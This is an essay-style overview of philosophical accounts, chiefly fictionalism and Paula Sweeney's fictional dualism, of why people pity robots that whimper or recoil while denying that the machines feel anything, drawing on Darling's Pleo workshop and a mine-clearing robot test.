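# Fictionalist and dualist accounts of people's responses to robots showing pain-like behaviour

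## The puzzle of feeling for a robot believed to feel nothing

Many people find it hard to hurt a robot that whimpers or struggles, or to watch somebody else do it. They wince, protest or refuse, even though most of them say the machine feels nothing. According to fictionalist accounts, people imagine the robot's pain and respond to it roughly as they respond to the pain of a character in a film. The best known of these accounts is fictional dualism. In *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, the philosopher Paula Sweeney (2021) describes a social robot as a mechanical object with an imagined character laid over it. The explanation matters for ethics because some writers treat people's distress as a reason to protect robots, but Sweeney does not.

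### Robot dinosaurs in Geneva, a mine-clearing robot in Arizona

Pleo was a toy dinosaur about the size of a small cat, with rubbery green skin, big eyes and sensors for touch, sound and tilt. If someone picked it up by the tail, it squirmed, shook its head and whimpered, and its cries grew louder the longer it hung there. In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, Kate Darling (2021) describes how she got a friend to do this with her own Pleo and soon wanted him to stop. When he put it down, she stroked it to make it feel better. She knew exactly how the toy's program worked, and her behaviour embarrassed her.

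Darling later ran a workshop with Hannes Gassert at the LIFT13 conference in Geneva. About 30 people, aged roughly 25 to 40, took part without knowing what the organisers had planned. They formed five groups, and each group got a Pleo to play with, name and dress up for a fashion contest. After about 45 minutes, the organisers announced a coffee break and told everyone to tie the Pleos to the table legs to stop the robots from escaping. After the break, the organisers said the robots had tried to escape anyway and told the groups to hit them as punishment.

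People protested. Some tapped their robot softly on the back, hoping that this would do. The organisers assured them that it was fine to damage the toys, but this made no difference. One participant took her group's Pleo in her arms so that nobody could strike it. Another removed her robot's batteries and sheepishly explained that she was trying to spare it the pain. Then the organisers pulled a tablecloth off a bench and revealed a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. Still nobody would damage a robot. Darling and Gassert offered to spare a group's robot if one of its members hit another group's with the hammer. One woman agreed, but she stopped in mid-swing, petted the dinosaur and gave up. Finally they threatened to destroy all five robots unless somebody took the hatchet to one. A man volunteered his own group's Pleo and struck it several times before it stopped moving. In an earlier account,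 which Sweeney quotes, Darling adds that the robot whimpered as it broke and that most of the onlookers giggled nervously.

In the discussion afterwards, the participants said that mistreating the robots had made them uncomfortable. Most of them thought legal protection for robots was ridiculous, and everyone agreed that a Pleo was an unfeeling machine.

Darling says herself that the workshop was not science. It had no control group, and the set-up pushed people strongly towards seeing the robots as living things. Sweeney points out that the word "kill" may have encouraged this. The names, the costumes and the story about the escape may have done so too, since each group had spent most of an hour giving its robot a personality before the hatchet appeared. The agreement that Pleos feel nothing is also weak evidence, because people gave it aloud, in a group, to the organisers. The workshop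 therefore supports only a modest claim, that adults who will say a toy feels nothing can still be very reluctant to hit it. Later accounts tend to overstate even that. Amanda Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, writes that the participants refused to "torture and kill" the robots, and leaves out the man who went through with it.

The other case comes from Joel Garreau's Washington Post feature *Bots on The Ground* (2007), which describes a live-fire test at the Yuma Test Grounds in Arizona. Mark Tilden, a robotics physicist at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, had built a five-foot robot, modelled on a stick insect, that cleared mines by setting them off. Each explosion blew off a leg, and the robot then got up, adjusted its gait and carried on, until it was pulling itself forward on its last leg. Tilden was ecstatic, because the machine was working as he had intended. The Army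 colonel in command called the test inhumane and ordered it to stop, because he could not stand the pathos of watching the burned and crippled machine drag itself along.

This anecdote is less well documented than Darling's. Garreau seems to have heard it from Tilden, and he gives no date for the test, does not name the colonel and quotes no other witness. Nobody recorded what the colonel believed about the robot. A short retelling in New Atlas supposed that he had seen the same thing happen to people, which is a reasonable guess. If the story is even roughly true, the colonel was responding to a robot that merely kept moving while badly damaged. Unlike in the workshop, the robot had not been designed to be lovable, and no organiser was coaxing him to treat it as a pet.

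### Responding to pain that one denies

The puzzle is that people respond to the robot as if it were in pain, though most of them deny that it is. Their reaction would make sense if they mistook the robot for a living thing.

Some children come close to believing that a robot feels. Darling retells a demonstration from the Radiolab podcast in which six children of about seven or eight held three things upside down: a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby, a talking toy that exclaims "Me scared!" when upside down. They held the Barbie until their arms tired, after about five minutes, but put the hamster back after eight seconds on average and the Furby after about a minute. When the host asked whether the Furby felt fear as they did, some said yes, some said no and some were unsure. A child who half believes that a toy is frightened has a reason to turn it the right way up, but Darling comforted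 the Pleo when her friend dangled it even though she had no such belief.

To compare the explanations more easily, imagine a simpler machine, a small robot with a sensor in its elbow. When someone bends its arm past a certain angle, the robot plays a whimpering sound and pulls the arm back. The person knows how this works but still flinches and lets go. The whimper and withdrawal are pain-like behaviour, meaning movements, sounds or expressions that would pass for signs of pain in a human or an animal, whatever their cause. Sharkey describes a similar experiment with a real robot, in which an object struck the arm of a Nao, a small humanoid, and bent its elbow. The researchers' program produced a "pain" signal and linked it to the sight of the object, so that the robot could move out of the way the next time.

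Whether such a machine is a social robot depends on the definition. Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, reserve the term for robots designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways, which includes Pleo but excludes the mine-clearing robot. Sweeney counts any robot that people respond to socially, whether or not it was designed for that, and so includes the Roomba vacuum cleaners that some owners name and talk to. Her broader definition suits the puzzle better, because the colonel's reaction needs explaining as much as the reactions in Geneva do.

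Some strong feelings about machines fall outside the puzzle. Garreau also tells of a bomb-disposal technician in Iraq who carried the remains of his robot, Scooby-Doo, into a repair shop in a small box. He wanted that robot back, not a new one. People can feel much the same about a wedding ring or an old bicycle, and Sweeney calls this attachment. A bicycle's owner is sad when it gets damaged but does not feel for the bicycle. Empathy, as Darling uses the word, is a reaction to another individual's emotional state, and Sweeney suggests that empathy sets people's reactions to social robots apart from their reactions to other objects.

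Someone who has lived with a robot for years may well feel both attachment and empathy, as the technician perhaps did. Sweeney therefore sets owners aside and considers harm to a robot in which the onlooker has invested nothing. The robot with the bent arm is likewise best treated as a stranger's machine that the person has only just encountered. This makes the puzzle harder, because attachment to a bicycle requires only that the bicycle exist, whereas empathy seems to require somebody whose state one is reacting to, and the person who lets go of the arm says there is nobody.

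### Three questions that are easily confused

Discussions of such cases often conflate three questions: why people respond as they do, whether the robot feels anything, and what people owe it.

Experiments can help explain why someone lets go of the robot's arm, but measuring how upset onlookers are won't settle whether the robot feels anything. What people owe the robot is a third, moral question, usually put in terms of moral standing or moral status (used interchangeably here). A being has moral standing if people owe it consideration for its own sake. A ban on bending the robot's arm because the robot is expensive, or because children might learn cruelty from it, would not give the robot moral standing.

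People combine the answers in different ways. The participants in Geneva felt bad for the Pleos, denied that the robots felt anything and saw no case for protecting them by law. Darling shares the first two attitudes but has argued that the law might protect social robots. The philosopher John Danaher holds that a robot that behaves roughly like an animal with moral status should have that status too, whatever goes on inside it. Sharkey reports this position and rejects it.

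Sweeney argues that people's empathy is for a fiction, so it gives no reason to grant the robot rights. This moral conclusion needs support, because explaining where a feeling comes from does not show how much weight to give it. She makes a similar point against her opponents. The colonel's distress over the machine may have felt just like distress over a mine-sniffing dog, but it does not follow that the machine and the dog deserve the same treatment.

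### Pain, nociception and present robots

The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind associated with actual or potential tissue damage. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of something harmful, together with the reflexes that follow, and it can occur without awareness. Sharkey explains that pain and damage can also each occur without the other, since people can feel pain in an amputated limb and soldiers wounded in battle sometimes notice nothing until later.

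Animals cannot report what they feel, so researchers need indirect ways to tell pain from reflex. Sharkey describes experiments on trout by Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon. They injected some fish with bee venom or vinegar and others with harmless saline, and handled the rest without injecting them. The fish given venom or vinegar behaved as though in distress and responded abnormally to changes in their tank. Morphine returned their behaviour to normal. Critics still attribute the results to nociception, but the experimenters had at least done more than judge the fish by appearances.

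Sharkey argues that present robots meet few of the criteria that biologists apply to animals. They have no central nervous system, and no painkiller would change what they do. A simpler explanation for a robot dog's yelp when kicked is that somebody designed it to yelp. Engineers who set out to give robots pain have so far built reflexes, such as an arm that backs away from a collision. Sharkey also argues that a living body maintains its own organisation, whereas a robot is an assembly of parts that others make and can replace. On the account she favours, feelings such as hunger and displeasure develop from the body's work of maintaining itself. These arguments seem sufficient for the robot on the table, since its sensor and program account for everything it does. The question remains open for future machines. Sharkey sees little reason to think that robots able to feel pain will ever exist,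 but the painkiller test presupposes an animal's chemistry, so a machine would fail it whether or not it felt anything. Danaher calls the demand for a biological body a prejudice. Among the others whose views Sharkey reports, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building vulnerable machines that must regulate their own condition, in the hope that something equivalent to feelings would develop. Jeff Sebo would give a being of uncertain sentience moral weight in proportion to the chance that it is sentient.

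### Fictionalism, and two meanings of "dualism"

Fictionalism about a subject is the view that talk of it, or responses to it, belong to a fiction and don't require believing that it is real. Someone who says that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street is neither lying nor confused about who really lived in London. A fictionalist about robot pain takes the same view of a person who lets go of the robot's arm and says "sorry, did that hurt?"

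Fictionalism has a descriptive form and a prescriptive one, which philosophers call hermeneutic and revolutionary fictionalism. Descriptive fictionalism claims that people already treat the robot's pain as a fiction, and prescriptive fictionalism that they should, whether or not they do now. If most people who flinch turned out to half believe that the robot is hurting, as some of the children did with the Furby, that would count against the descriptive claim. The prescriptive claim could still be right, and might even seem more useful as advice to people who were confused. Sweeney makes both kinds of claim, saying that people who feel for a robot have created a character for it and proposing that people should conceive of robots in this way.

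Her word "dualism" can mislead, because in philosophy it usually means mind-body dualism, the view that minds are distinct from bodies, which most people associate with Descartes. Descartes thought animals were something like clockwork, without awareness, and his follower Malebranche wrote that they cry without pain. Both were making claims about what animals really have or lack. In the case of the bent arm, fictional dualism distinguishes the machine on the table from a small frightened creature that the person holding the arm has imagined. This view does not credit the robot with a mind of any kind, and a person can accept it while believing that human minds are nothing more than working brains.

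## Make-believe and the paradox of fiction

Fictionalists compare the whimpering robot to a character in a film. But philosophers also disagree about how people can feel for film characters, a problem known as the paradox of fiction. A fictionalist about robot pain has to solve this problem, and the solution affects what the theory implies about the person who lets go of the robot's arm. On some solutions she pities the robot, on others she feels something that only resembles pity, and on one her response is irrational.

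### Three claims that cannot all be true

Each of these claims seems right, but they are inconsistent:

1. People feel for fictional characters. They pity Anna Karenina, for example.
2. Feeling for someone requires believing that he or she exists.
3. People do not believe that fictional characters exist.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction*, Colin Radford introduced the puzzle in 1975, though his article does not use this three-part wording. Steven Schneider sets out Radford's reasoning in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction*. Suppose a friend's account of somebody's terrible misfortune brings you close to tears, and then the friend admits to having made it up. You stop feeling pity, and you may feel embarrassed at having believed the story. Radford concluded that the pity had depended on the belief. This fitted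 the theory of emotion most philosophers then held, on which fearing a dog involves believing it could hurt you.

Radford also defended the third claim against the suggestion that absorbed readers and viewers forget that the story is fiction. If they forgot, they would hardly enjoy being sad or frightened, as audiences often do. They would also try to help, but audiences of *Romeo and Juliet* don't intervene when Tybalt kills Mercutio.

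### Ways out of the paradox

Radford kept all three claims but read the second as a rule about rational feeling. He thought that people can be moved by what they know to be unreal, but that they are incoherent when this happens. He did not find this shameful, and compared it to dreading death while believing that death is only a dreamless sleep. Schneider notes that hardly anyone has adopted this view, probably because it does not explain how the feeling comes about. It also assumes that a feeling makes sense only if its object is real. Fabrice Teroni has proposed instead that an emotion about a character is correct if it matches what is true in the story. Fear for the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* is correct if the text puts them in danger. By that standard, it could be correct within a fiction to pity a robot that whimpers, but not one that hums contentedly.

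Peter Lamarque and Noël Carroll reject the second claim, holding that a thought can move someone whether or not they believe it. Murray Smith, who agrees, asks readers to imagine gripping a knife by the blade while someone pulls it out of their hand. Most people shudder, though none believes the knife is there. The theory also explains why cinema audiences stay in their seats, since they never believe the killer on the screen is real. Radford replied in 1982 that a thought about a monster cannot hurt anyone either, so fear of it is just as puzzling. Lamarque and Carroll still need to explain why merely having the thought should be so moving. Malcolm Turvey adds that film audiences can respond directly to the image, without an intervening thought. His point applies even better to the robot, since a person may flinch at the whimper before thinking anything.

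Other philosophers say that emotions need neither beliefs nor thoughts. On this view, which goes back to William James, an emotion is a conscious feeling, a bodily change or the perception of a bodily change, so a viewer with a pounding heart and a sense of dread really is afraid. But emotions also seem to involve judging that something matters, and it is unclear whether anyone can care in that way about a person who does not exist. Bodily reactions also explain some emotions better than others. A sudden whimper could startle someone into dropping the robot's arm, but being startled would not explain why she refuses to bend it again a minute later.

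The remaining option is to reject the third claim and say that people do believe in the characters, briefly or partly. Samuel Taylor Coleridge's "willing suspension of disbelief" is the best-known version. Kendall Walton objects that viewers who even slightly suspected a film monster was real would think of calling the police, and they don't. Jake Quilty-Dunn defends a narrower version, in which a viewer's perceptual system represents a face as present on the screen even though the viewer knows there is none. The flinch at a robot could likewise come from perception and persist despite what the person knows.

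Richard Moran doubts that there was ever a paradox. People have feelings about past events, and about things that could have happened to them but did not, and nobody finds this strange. He thinks Radford's examples give too narrow a picture of ordinary emotion.

### How Walton's game of make-believe works

Walton rejects the first claim, with qualifications. His theory, which writers on robots borrow most often, starts from children's games.

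In one of Walton's examples, children use globs of mud as pies and an orange crate as an oven. The mud and the crate are props, real things that guide what the players imagine. The game has a rule that whenever there is a glob of mud in the crate, there is a pie in the oven. Walton calls rules that determine what is true in a game principles of generation, or constituent principles, and he calls anything true in the game "fictional". If a glob rolls into the crate unseen, it is fictional that there is a pie in the oven, even though none of the players knows it. What is fictional therefore depends on the props and the rules, and players can be wrong about it.

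A novel or a film works the same way, with its words or images as props. The rules need not be explicit, and one person can play alone by rules that nobody else recognises.

In the case of the bent arm, the robot is the prop. One rule might be that the robot is in pain when it whimpers, and another that it is trying to get away when it pulls back its arm. Under the first rule, it is fictional that the robot is in pain whenever it whimpers, even if its arm has caught in a drawer and nobody is near. If its speaker breaks, whether it is still fictional that bending the arm hurts the robot depends on whether the rule ties pain to the sound or to the bent elbow. People who have never discussed the rules might disagree about that.

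Nobody tells users these rules. The philosopher Takuya Mizukami, who applied Walton's theory to social robots in 2020, argues that designers establish them by building the robot so that users sense an agent. Mizukami compares the user to a child with a cloth doll. The child imagines that the doll is a baby, rather than just imagining a baby, and the user likewise imagines that the robot is an agent.

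The person bending the arm also contributes to the game, because her action makes it fictional that she is hurting the robot. Children playing with dolls or mud contribute to their games in the same way, but a cinema audience has no such part in the film.

Imagining that something is true differs from pretending that it is. Someone who pretends behaves as if something were true while knowing that it is not, like a child who swings a baseball bat as a sword. Imagining requires no behaviour and often no decision. Walton accepts that much of it comes unbidden, so people feel more as if they are watching their imaginings than creating them. Somebody who watches silently while another person bends the robot's arm may imagine that it hurts without pretending anything. If she strokes the elbow and says "sorry", she behaves as if it had hurt, and that may count as pretending. A bored demonstrator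 could also say "sorry" without imagining any pain. Critics who object that people interacting with robots are not pretending may therefore be right, but their objection does not show that these people are not imagining.

Walton describes a man, Charles, watching a film in which green slime advances towards the camera. Charles's heart races and he grips his chair. Walton says Charles is not literally afraid, because he does not believe he is in danger. Instead he has "quasi-fear", which comes from his true belief that in the game the slime is about to get him. Likewise, the person holding the robot's arm correctly believes that in the game the robot is hurt, and this belief produces quasi-pity. She has no false belief about the machine, so her beliefs do not contradict each other.

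### Objections to make-believe, and an extension to robots

Walton's critics mostly object that his account does not match the experience of watching a film. Carroll says that if his horror at *The Exorcist* had been make-believe, he could have declined to feel it, but he could not. Viewers also cannot make themselves feel horror when a film's monster is merely silly. Glenn Hartz describes going to a tear-jerker with his daughter, finding it artless, longing for it to end, and crying anyway.

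Alex Neill answers part of this by reading Walton as accepting that Charles's sensations, such as his racing heart, are real and questioning only whether they amount to fear. The lack of control is also less damaging than Carroll suggests if imagining can be involuntary. Kate Darling wanted her friend to put the dinosaur down even though the wish embarrassed her. If she could not help imagining that it was in distress, that would explain her reaction as well as believing it would.

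Carroll's further objection is harder to answer. He grants that players may be unaware of some of a game's rules, but finds it incredible that they could be unaware of playing at all, since make-believe surely requires an intention to pretend. Walton can reply that the intention is not needed, but calling the response a "game" then explains less than it seemed to. His claim is then only that people imagine something in response to a prop, according to rules they have picked up without noticing.

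Stacie Friend questions whether real emotions and quasi-emotions are two distinct kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that emotions vary in how they feel, how they affect the body, how they motivate and what they evaluate, and that none of these differences cleanly separates fictional emotions from ordinary ones. Some feelings about fiction move people to act, whereas admiration for a real person may not. If Friend is right, a fictionalist about robots need only claim that people's pity comes from something they imagine, not that it is second-rate.

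In *Applying the Theory of Make-Believe to Human-Robot Interaction*, Rueben and colleagues (2020) use Walton's theory to explain how people can treat a robot as a dog, or as having intentions, emotions or a personality, while believing that it cannot really have such traits. They propose several extensions to the theory and give an informal account of the interaction from the human's point of view. They also discuss what this implies for how people make attributions and use mental models, which are their working ideas of how something will behave. Mental models matter more for robots than for novels because they help people predict what the robot will do. Someone who thinks "it hates having its arm bent" will correctly expect a whimper the next time, even if she takes the thought to be true only in the game of make-believe.

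### Kusano's paradox of social robots

The paradox of fiction does not carry over to robots unchanged. The Japanese science-fiction writer Gengen Kusano shows why in a paper on robot ethics and the theory of fiction, Kusano (草野, 2022), *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*. Anna Karenina does not exist, but the robot does. If it ran amok, people would be afraid of it, and nobody would doubt that their fear was genuine. Kusano therefore restricts the puzzle to social emotions, such as trust and gratitude, in which people treat something as having a mind:

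1. In everyday use, people have genuine social emotions towards robots.
2. Having a social emotion towards something requires believing that its mental states are real.
3. People do not believe that a robot's mental states are real.

Pity for the robot with the bent arm fits this version, because the person believes the robot exists but doubts that it is in pain.

For the first claim, Kusano cites an experiment by Tetsuo Ono and Daisuke Sakamoto in which a robot joined a conversation between two people and agreed or disagreed with them. People moved more and came closer to the robot when it agreed with them. When it treated the two unequally, participants scolded it, and their impressions of each other got worse. For the second, Kusano gives the example of someone who enjoys an online chat, learns that the other party is a program, and can no longer feel the same way. This is an intuition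 rather than a finding, and people may well differ over it. For the third, Kusano observes that when a robot goes wrong, its users look for the fault instead of holding the robot responsible. They would no more forgive a repaired robot than a repaired clock. The scolding in Ono and Sakamoto's experiment fits badly with this, because scolding looks like a way of holding something responsible.

Mizukami solves the puzzle as Walton would, by denying that the emotions are genuine. Kusano objects that this misdescribes what people do. On Kusano's reading, Walton's players consciously understand that they are in a game that calls for imagining. A person watching a robot in a play may understand this, but the people who matter for robot ethics seem to treat their dealings with robots seriously. Kusano compares them to a community that believes a myth is fact. The myth prompts its hearers to imagine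 things, but it is not fiction for them, because they are not aware of playing a game. The claim that robot users are playing a game would need psychological evidence, and Kusano thinks nobody has yet made the case.

The demand for evidence is reasonable, but Kusano holds Walton to a stricter condition than Walton sets, since Walton allows the rules of a game to be implicit and the players to accept them tacitly. The comparison with myth is also imperfect, because villagers who believe a myth lack the disbelief that creates the puzzle. The person at the table says, and apparently believes, that the robot feels nothing, so in this respect she is closer to the reader of a novel. The objection is stronger against the idea that people knowingly play at caring for robots than against the idea that they imagine a feeling creature without reflecting on it.

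Kusano finds the suspension of disbelief no more convincing as an explanation for robots than for films, because people do not decide to suspend anything when they turn a robot on. Naoko Ishida's work on fiction offers a more promising proposal, based on two mental functions that operate by degrees. One immerses a person in the story, and the other keeps track of the background, such as the actors and special effects. When a camera appears in the shot by mistake, the second function takes over and the immersion ends. On this proposal, people are immersed in their interaction with a robot until it malfunctions or bores them, and then they see it as a device. All three claims in the paradox would then be true, but of different states of mind.

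This account describes long-term owners rather well. Kusano mentions a field trial in which children lost interest in a robot tutor within two weeks. The account is less helpful for someone who winces at the whimper while saying that the robot feels nothing, unless both functions can be fairly strong at once. Ishida's gradations allow for that, but then the alternation no longer explains the response, and how pity can exist alongside disbelief is again unexplained.

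### Where robots differ from novels and films

The edges of the screen, scratches on the print and the inability to look behind a character all remind a film's audience that they are watching a film. A novel's pages have a similar effect. Kusano calls such boundaries a last breakwater between fiction and reality, and points out that a robot has none, since it moves about in the same room as its user. This probably makes it easier to become absorbed, but it doesn't follow that the user ends up believing in the robot's pain. Make-believe often has no such boundary, since children share a space with their dolls and mud pies. Visible joints and a tinny speaker can also remind users that the robot is a machine.

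A robot also reacts to what people do to it. A reader can't change Anna Karenina's fate, but a robot whimpers because of what someone has just done to its arm. That person can feel responsible for the whimper and can stop it.

The most serious difference from responses to fiction may be that people act on their feelings about robots. *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots* (2023) raises this as a difficulty for Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer's theory that people treat social robots as depictions of agents. On that theory, people should feel for robots roughly as they feel for characters in films or novels, yet some people's reactions motivate them as ordinary emotions do. The commentary offers two ways of explaining this while keeping the theory. In another commentary, Gray and his co-authors (2023) go further, arguing that when something embodied moves and talks,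 people interact with it as an authentic agent with a mind rather than a mere representation.

Radford and Walton both cited the passivity of audiences as evidence that audiences do not believe what they see. The participant in Geneva who took the Pleo in her arms and the colonel who stopped the test in Arizona both acted, but action is also common in make-believe. In another of Walton's examples, a father plays a monster, and his child runs screaming into the next room and then comes straight back for more. Cinema audiences sit still partly because nothing they could do would help the character, whereas letting go of the robot's arm makes it true in the fiction that the pain has stopped, so letting go is poor evidence against make-believe.

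People's behaviour is more revealing when they give up something outside the game. Walton's child does not call the police. The participants in Geneva resisted the organisers but thought legal protection for robots ridiculous, which is roughly how people would behave if they knew where the game ended. The colonel, if the story is true, gave up a successful live-fire test. That is hard to describe as a move in a game and fits better with the view that people can feel real pity without a supporting belief. The behaviour that Gray and his co-authors describe is compatible with either view, unless people also believe that the robot has a mind, which most of them deny.

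Finally, damaging a robot can also harm the character it represents, whereas burning a copy of *Anna Karenina* does nothing to Anna. Squashing the mud flattens the imagined pie, and the hatchet in Geneva destroyed both the machine and the imagined dinosaur. An onlooker who protests may mind the waste, the character's suffering or both, and the protest alone does not show which. The robot with the bent arm avoids this problem because bending its elbow does not damage it, so anyone who still minds must be responding to the whimper and the recoil.

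### The charge of sentimentality

Critics have accused people who feel affection for robot pets of sentimentality since the first ones went on sale. In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) discussed Sony's robot dog AIBO and the hope that such machines could keep lonely old people company. He called affection for them sentimentality "of a morally deplorable sort". A sentimental person, in this sense, misjudges the world in order to enjoy a feeling. If people can feel for a robot without believing that it feels anything, they can answer this accusation.

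Sparrow starts from the fact that a robot dog only imitates emotion. He then claims that emotions have proper objects, so it is reasonable to feel about a robot as one might feel about a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee, but love and grief are inappropriate. He adds that people could love a robot pet as they love a real one only if they believed that it loved them back. Since owners know they have bought a machine, he concludes that this belief must be subconscious. He thinks people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that they breach it when they spend time and energy on a worthless relationship. He considers the owners more foolish than wicked, and directs his moral criticism mainly at designers and sellers who intend or foresee the delusion.

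The step to a subconscious belief depends on the paradox's second claim, that feeling for something requires believing in it. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, draws on philosophers' and cognitive scientists' attempts to solve the paradox to deny that people's feelings for robot pets are sentimental. In Kusano's summary, Rodogno treats these feelings as the same in kind as feelings for fictional characters, and holds that they occur in a "non-serious" mode of thinking, cut off from the person's other beliefs. A threat or a question of blame would switch the person back to the serious mode. If that is right, someone who feels for a robot dog need be no more deluded than someone who cries over a novel.

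Sparrow leaves some room for this answer. He does not object to people enjoying a robot as they enjoy a television, a video game or a spinning top, and imaginative involvement with a robot could well be enjoyment of this kind. He would presumably reply that nobody relies on Anna Karenina for company, and that an old woman who arranges her days around a robot dog is no longer treating it as make-believe. This reply has some force in the case of companion robots, but little in the case of someone who lets go of a whimpering robot's arm, because she has formed no relationship with the robot and her response lasts only about a second.

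Rodogno also considers what would follow if people's feelings for robot pets were sentimental. He examines features that could make sentimentality bad or vicious, and concludes that they are not at issue here either. He does worry that widespread use of artificial companions could deprive people of valuable forms of life that help make them who they are. That worry would remain even if every owner understood what the robot was.

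According to Kusano, Rodogno also argues that if feelings for robots are irrational, so are feelings for fictional characters, and nobody thinks those need curing. Kusano disagrees, arguing that a frightened cinema-goer can remember that it is only a film, and so can correct the feeling if it starts to mislead. Robot users are not always aware that any fiction is involved, and may have nothing to remind them. Kusano's view is close to Sparrow's concern, but does not include the claim that users hold false beliefs.

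Kusano's remedy is prescriptive fictionalism, the advice that people should treat social relations with robots as fiction. Critics could review robots as they review films, and fault a robot for being so realistic that its users forget what it is. Kusano concedes that many readers value novels for that kind of forgetting, and that people could apply the advice too widely. Novels and plays have clear limits, but people who treat something that lives in their homes and answers them as fictional might begin to regard other human beings in the same way. Kusano has no answer to this yet. One could reply that human beings have minds and present robots do not, but then people would have to settle whether something has a mind before they could safely treat it as fiction.

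## Fictional dualism: a machine and an imagined character

Kusano doubts that people who respond to robots are aware of any fiction, whereas Sweeney thinks they have made one up themselves. On Sweeney's model, the person who lets go of the whimpering robot's arm is dealing with both a machine and a character she has imagined for it, and she pities the character. Sweeney starts from the experience of caring about characters in books and films, which Rodogno had already compared with affection for robot pets. She does not draw on Walton's theory of make-believe, although it fits hers well in places.

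### The object and the overlay

The mechanical object consists of a motor, a sensor in the elbow, a speaker and a program that connects them. The fictional overlay is a character with feelings, needs, beliefs and preferences, none of which the machine has. In Sweeney's everyday example, people pity a Roomba stuck under the sofa because they imagine it has wants that it can't satisfy there, and they chat to it because the character they have imagined would welcome a chat. She thinks the mine-clearing robot in Arizona likewise had an imagined character, who felt pain and fear when an explosion took off a leg.

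The character and the machine can change separately. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, imagines owning a PARO, a robotic baby seal that responds to stroking and speech, and calling it Snowy. Snowy makes her laugh and seems to care about her health. If the manufacturer fitted PAROs with a device that recorded private conversations, and sold the recordings to a marketing company, Snowy would behave exactly as before, though the machine would be rather different. An owner could also decide that Snowy was sulking when nothing in the machine had changed. The separation is incomplete, however. Sweeney expects an owner who read about the recording device to stop trusting Snowy.

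Sweeney offers the model as an alternative to two common ways of thinking about robots. Some writers compare them to domestic animals, and others regard them as tools that people should use with detachment. She agrees that robots are tools but sees no reason for detachment, since PARO works partly by making people fond of it. She also thinks a person can feel the same pity for a trapped Roomba as for a trapped gerbil without classing robots with animals.

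### Who makes up the character

In books and films, the writer establishes most of a character through actions, dialogue and dealings with other characters, and leaves the audience a little room for interpretation. Sweeney calls the audience's role passive character engagement. A child who gives a teddy bear thoughts and feelings is engaging actively. The bear's appearance may guide the child somewhat, as when a stern face suggests a grumpy bear, but the child invents everything else.

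A person interacting with a robot does some of each, and Sweeney thinks this combination is new to most adults. The designer provides a base, which is only independent movement in the Roomba but a mixture of movement, appearance, feel and sound in PARO. The user then builds a character on it, much as the child does with the bear. PARO's designers meant to prompt this, though the Roomba's presumably did not. Mark Tilden was trying to build a machine that would keep clearing mines, so it would be odd to call him the part-author of a suffering creature, even though his machine gave people the material to imagine one.

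Some users seem to know that people helped create the robot's character. In a study by de Graaf, Allouch and Klamer, which Sweeney cites as evidence that people trust robots, adults over 50 lived with a large robotic rabbit. One participant told the rabbit that she had little time to talk on Saturday because her son was coming and had priority. Another missed it when the study ended, and explained that it "had been given a personality". It is unclear whether she meant by the household or by the designers, but either would fit Sweeney's account.

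The user's part in inventing the character is also harder to notice with a robot than with a teddy bear. In a note, Sweeney reports Sherry Turkle's concern that a robot, unlike a stuffed animal, presents itself to a child as something that can feel. A child decides when the bear cries, but the robot on the table whimpers whenever its elbow passes a certain angle, so the person holding the arm may not feel that she has made anything up. As designers add speech, facial expressions and a scripted past, the user has less to invent, and her engagement becomes more like watching a film. Sweeney can accept this because she describes active engagement as a scale.

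### The bent arm, step by step

The whimper and the recoil come from the machine alone. They prompt the person holding the robot's arm to imagine a small creature that is in pain and wants her to stop. She pities the creature, lets go and apologizes to it. If asked whether the robot can feel, she says no, and she is right, because now she is talking about the machine.

The model's main attraction is that her pity and her denial are about different things and so do not conflict. It does not solve the paradox of fiction, but people evidently do respond this way to films.

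On this model, she should feel less pity if the robot gave an equally loud buzz instead of a whimper. The buzz might startle her just as much, but it would give her less to build a character from. She should feel more pity if the robot had a name and a life story. Sweeney cites an experiment, reported by Darling, in which giving a robot a name or a back story encouraged people to think of it in human terms.

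Fictional dualism also implies that a spectator's distress should pass quickly. In *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, Sweeney (2022) describes cinema audiences who leave in tears and laugh about it minutes later. She thinks people who watch somebody damage a robot recover in much the same way, whereas the sight of a living thing being hurt stays with them. She has no measurements of this and relies on her doubt that research has found long-term effects. A lasting reaction would not clearly refute her, because she accepts that some fictional characters stay with people for a long time, and she attributes an owner's grief for a PARO that "dies" to the loss of something with sentimental value. A useful study would compare people who had watched someone hurt an unfamiliar robot with people who had watched an equally upsetting film, some days afterwards.

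### Toggling between the character and the machine

Sweeney says that people can toggle between seeing the robot as a fictional sentient being and seeing it as a manufactured product. The person at the table can look at the joint, remember the sensor and bend the arm again to find the angle that sets off the whimper. Sweeney compares this to getting over the death of a favourite film character by remembering that the character is not a real person. She welcomes this ability because it lets people take comfort from a robot and still think clearly about what it is.

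Sweeney's descriptions of what people are aware of are hard to reconcile. In the 2021 paper, she says people easily stop seeing a robot for what it is, and once they have joined the character to the object in imagination, it takes effort to separate them. In the paper on trust, she says people know "on some level" that robots are objects, even while they are emotionally engaged. She needs this second claim to distinguish robot users from Wiley, a five-year-old in a thought experiment by the philosopher Jonathan Tallant. Wiley's sister tricks him into thinking his blackboard is communicating with him, and he comes to trust it. Sweeney says robot users do not share his false belief. But if they lose sight of the machine, they would seem to be in Wiley's position until they remember it.

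She could reply by distinguishing belief from attention. Someone absorbed in a film may not think about the cinema for an hour, but they never stop believing that they are sitting in one. Similarly, a robot user's attention can move from the machine to the character while their belief about the machine stays the same. This would explain how a person can wince while saying that the robot feels nothing, which would be puzzling if they alternated between believing in its pain and not believing in it.

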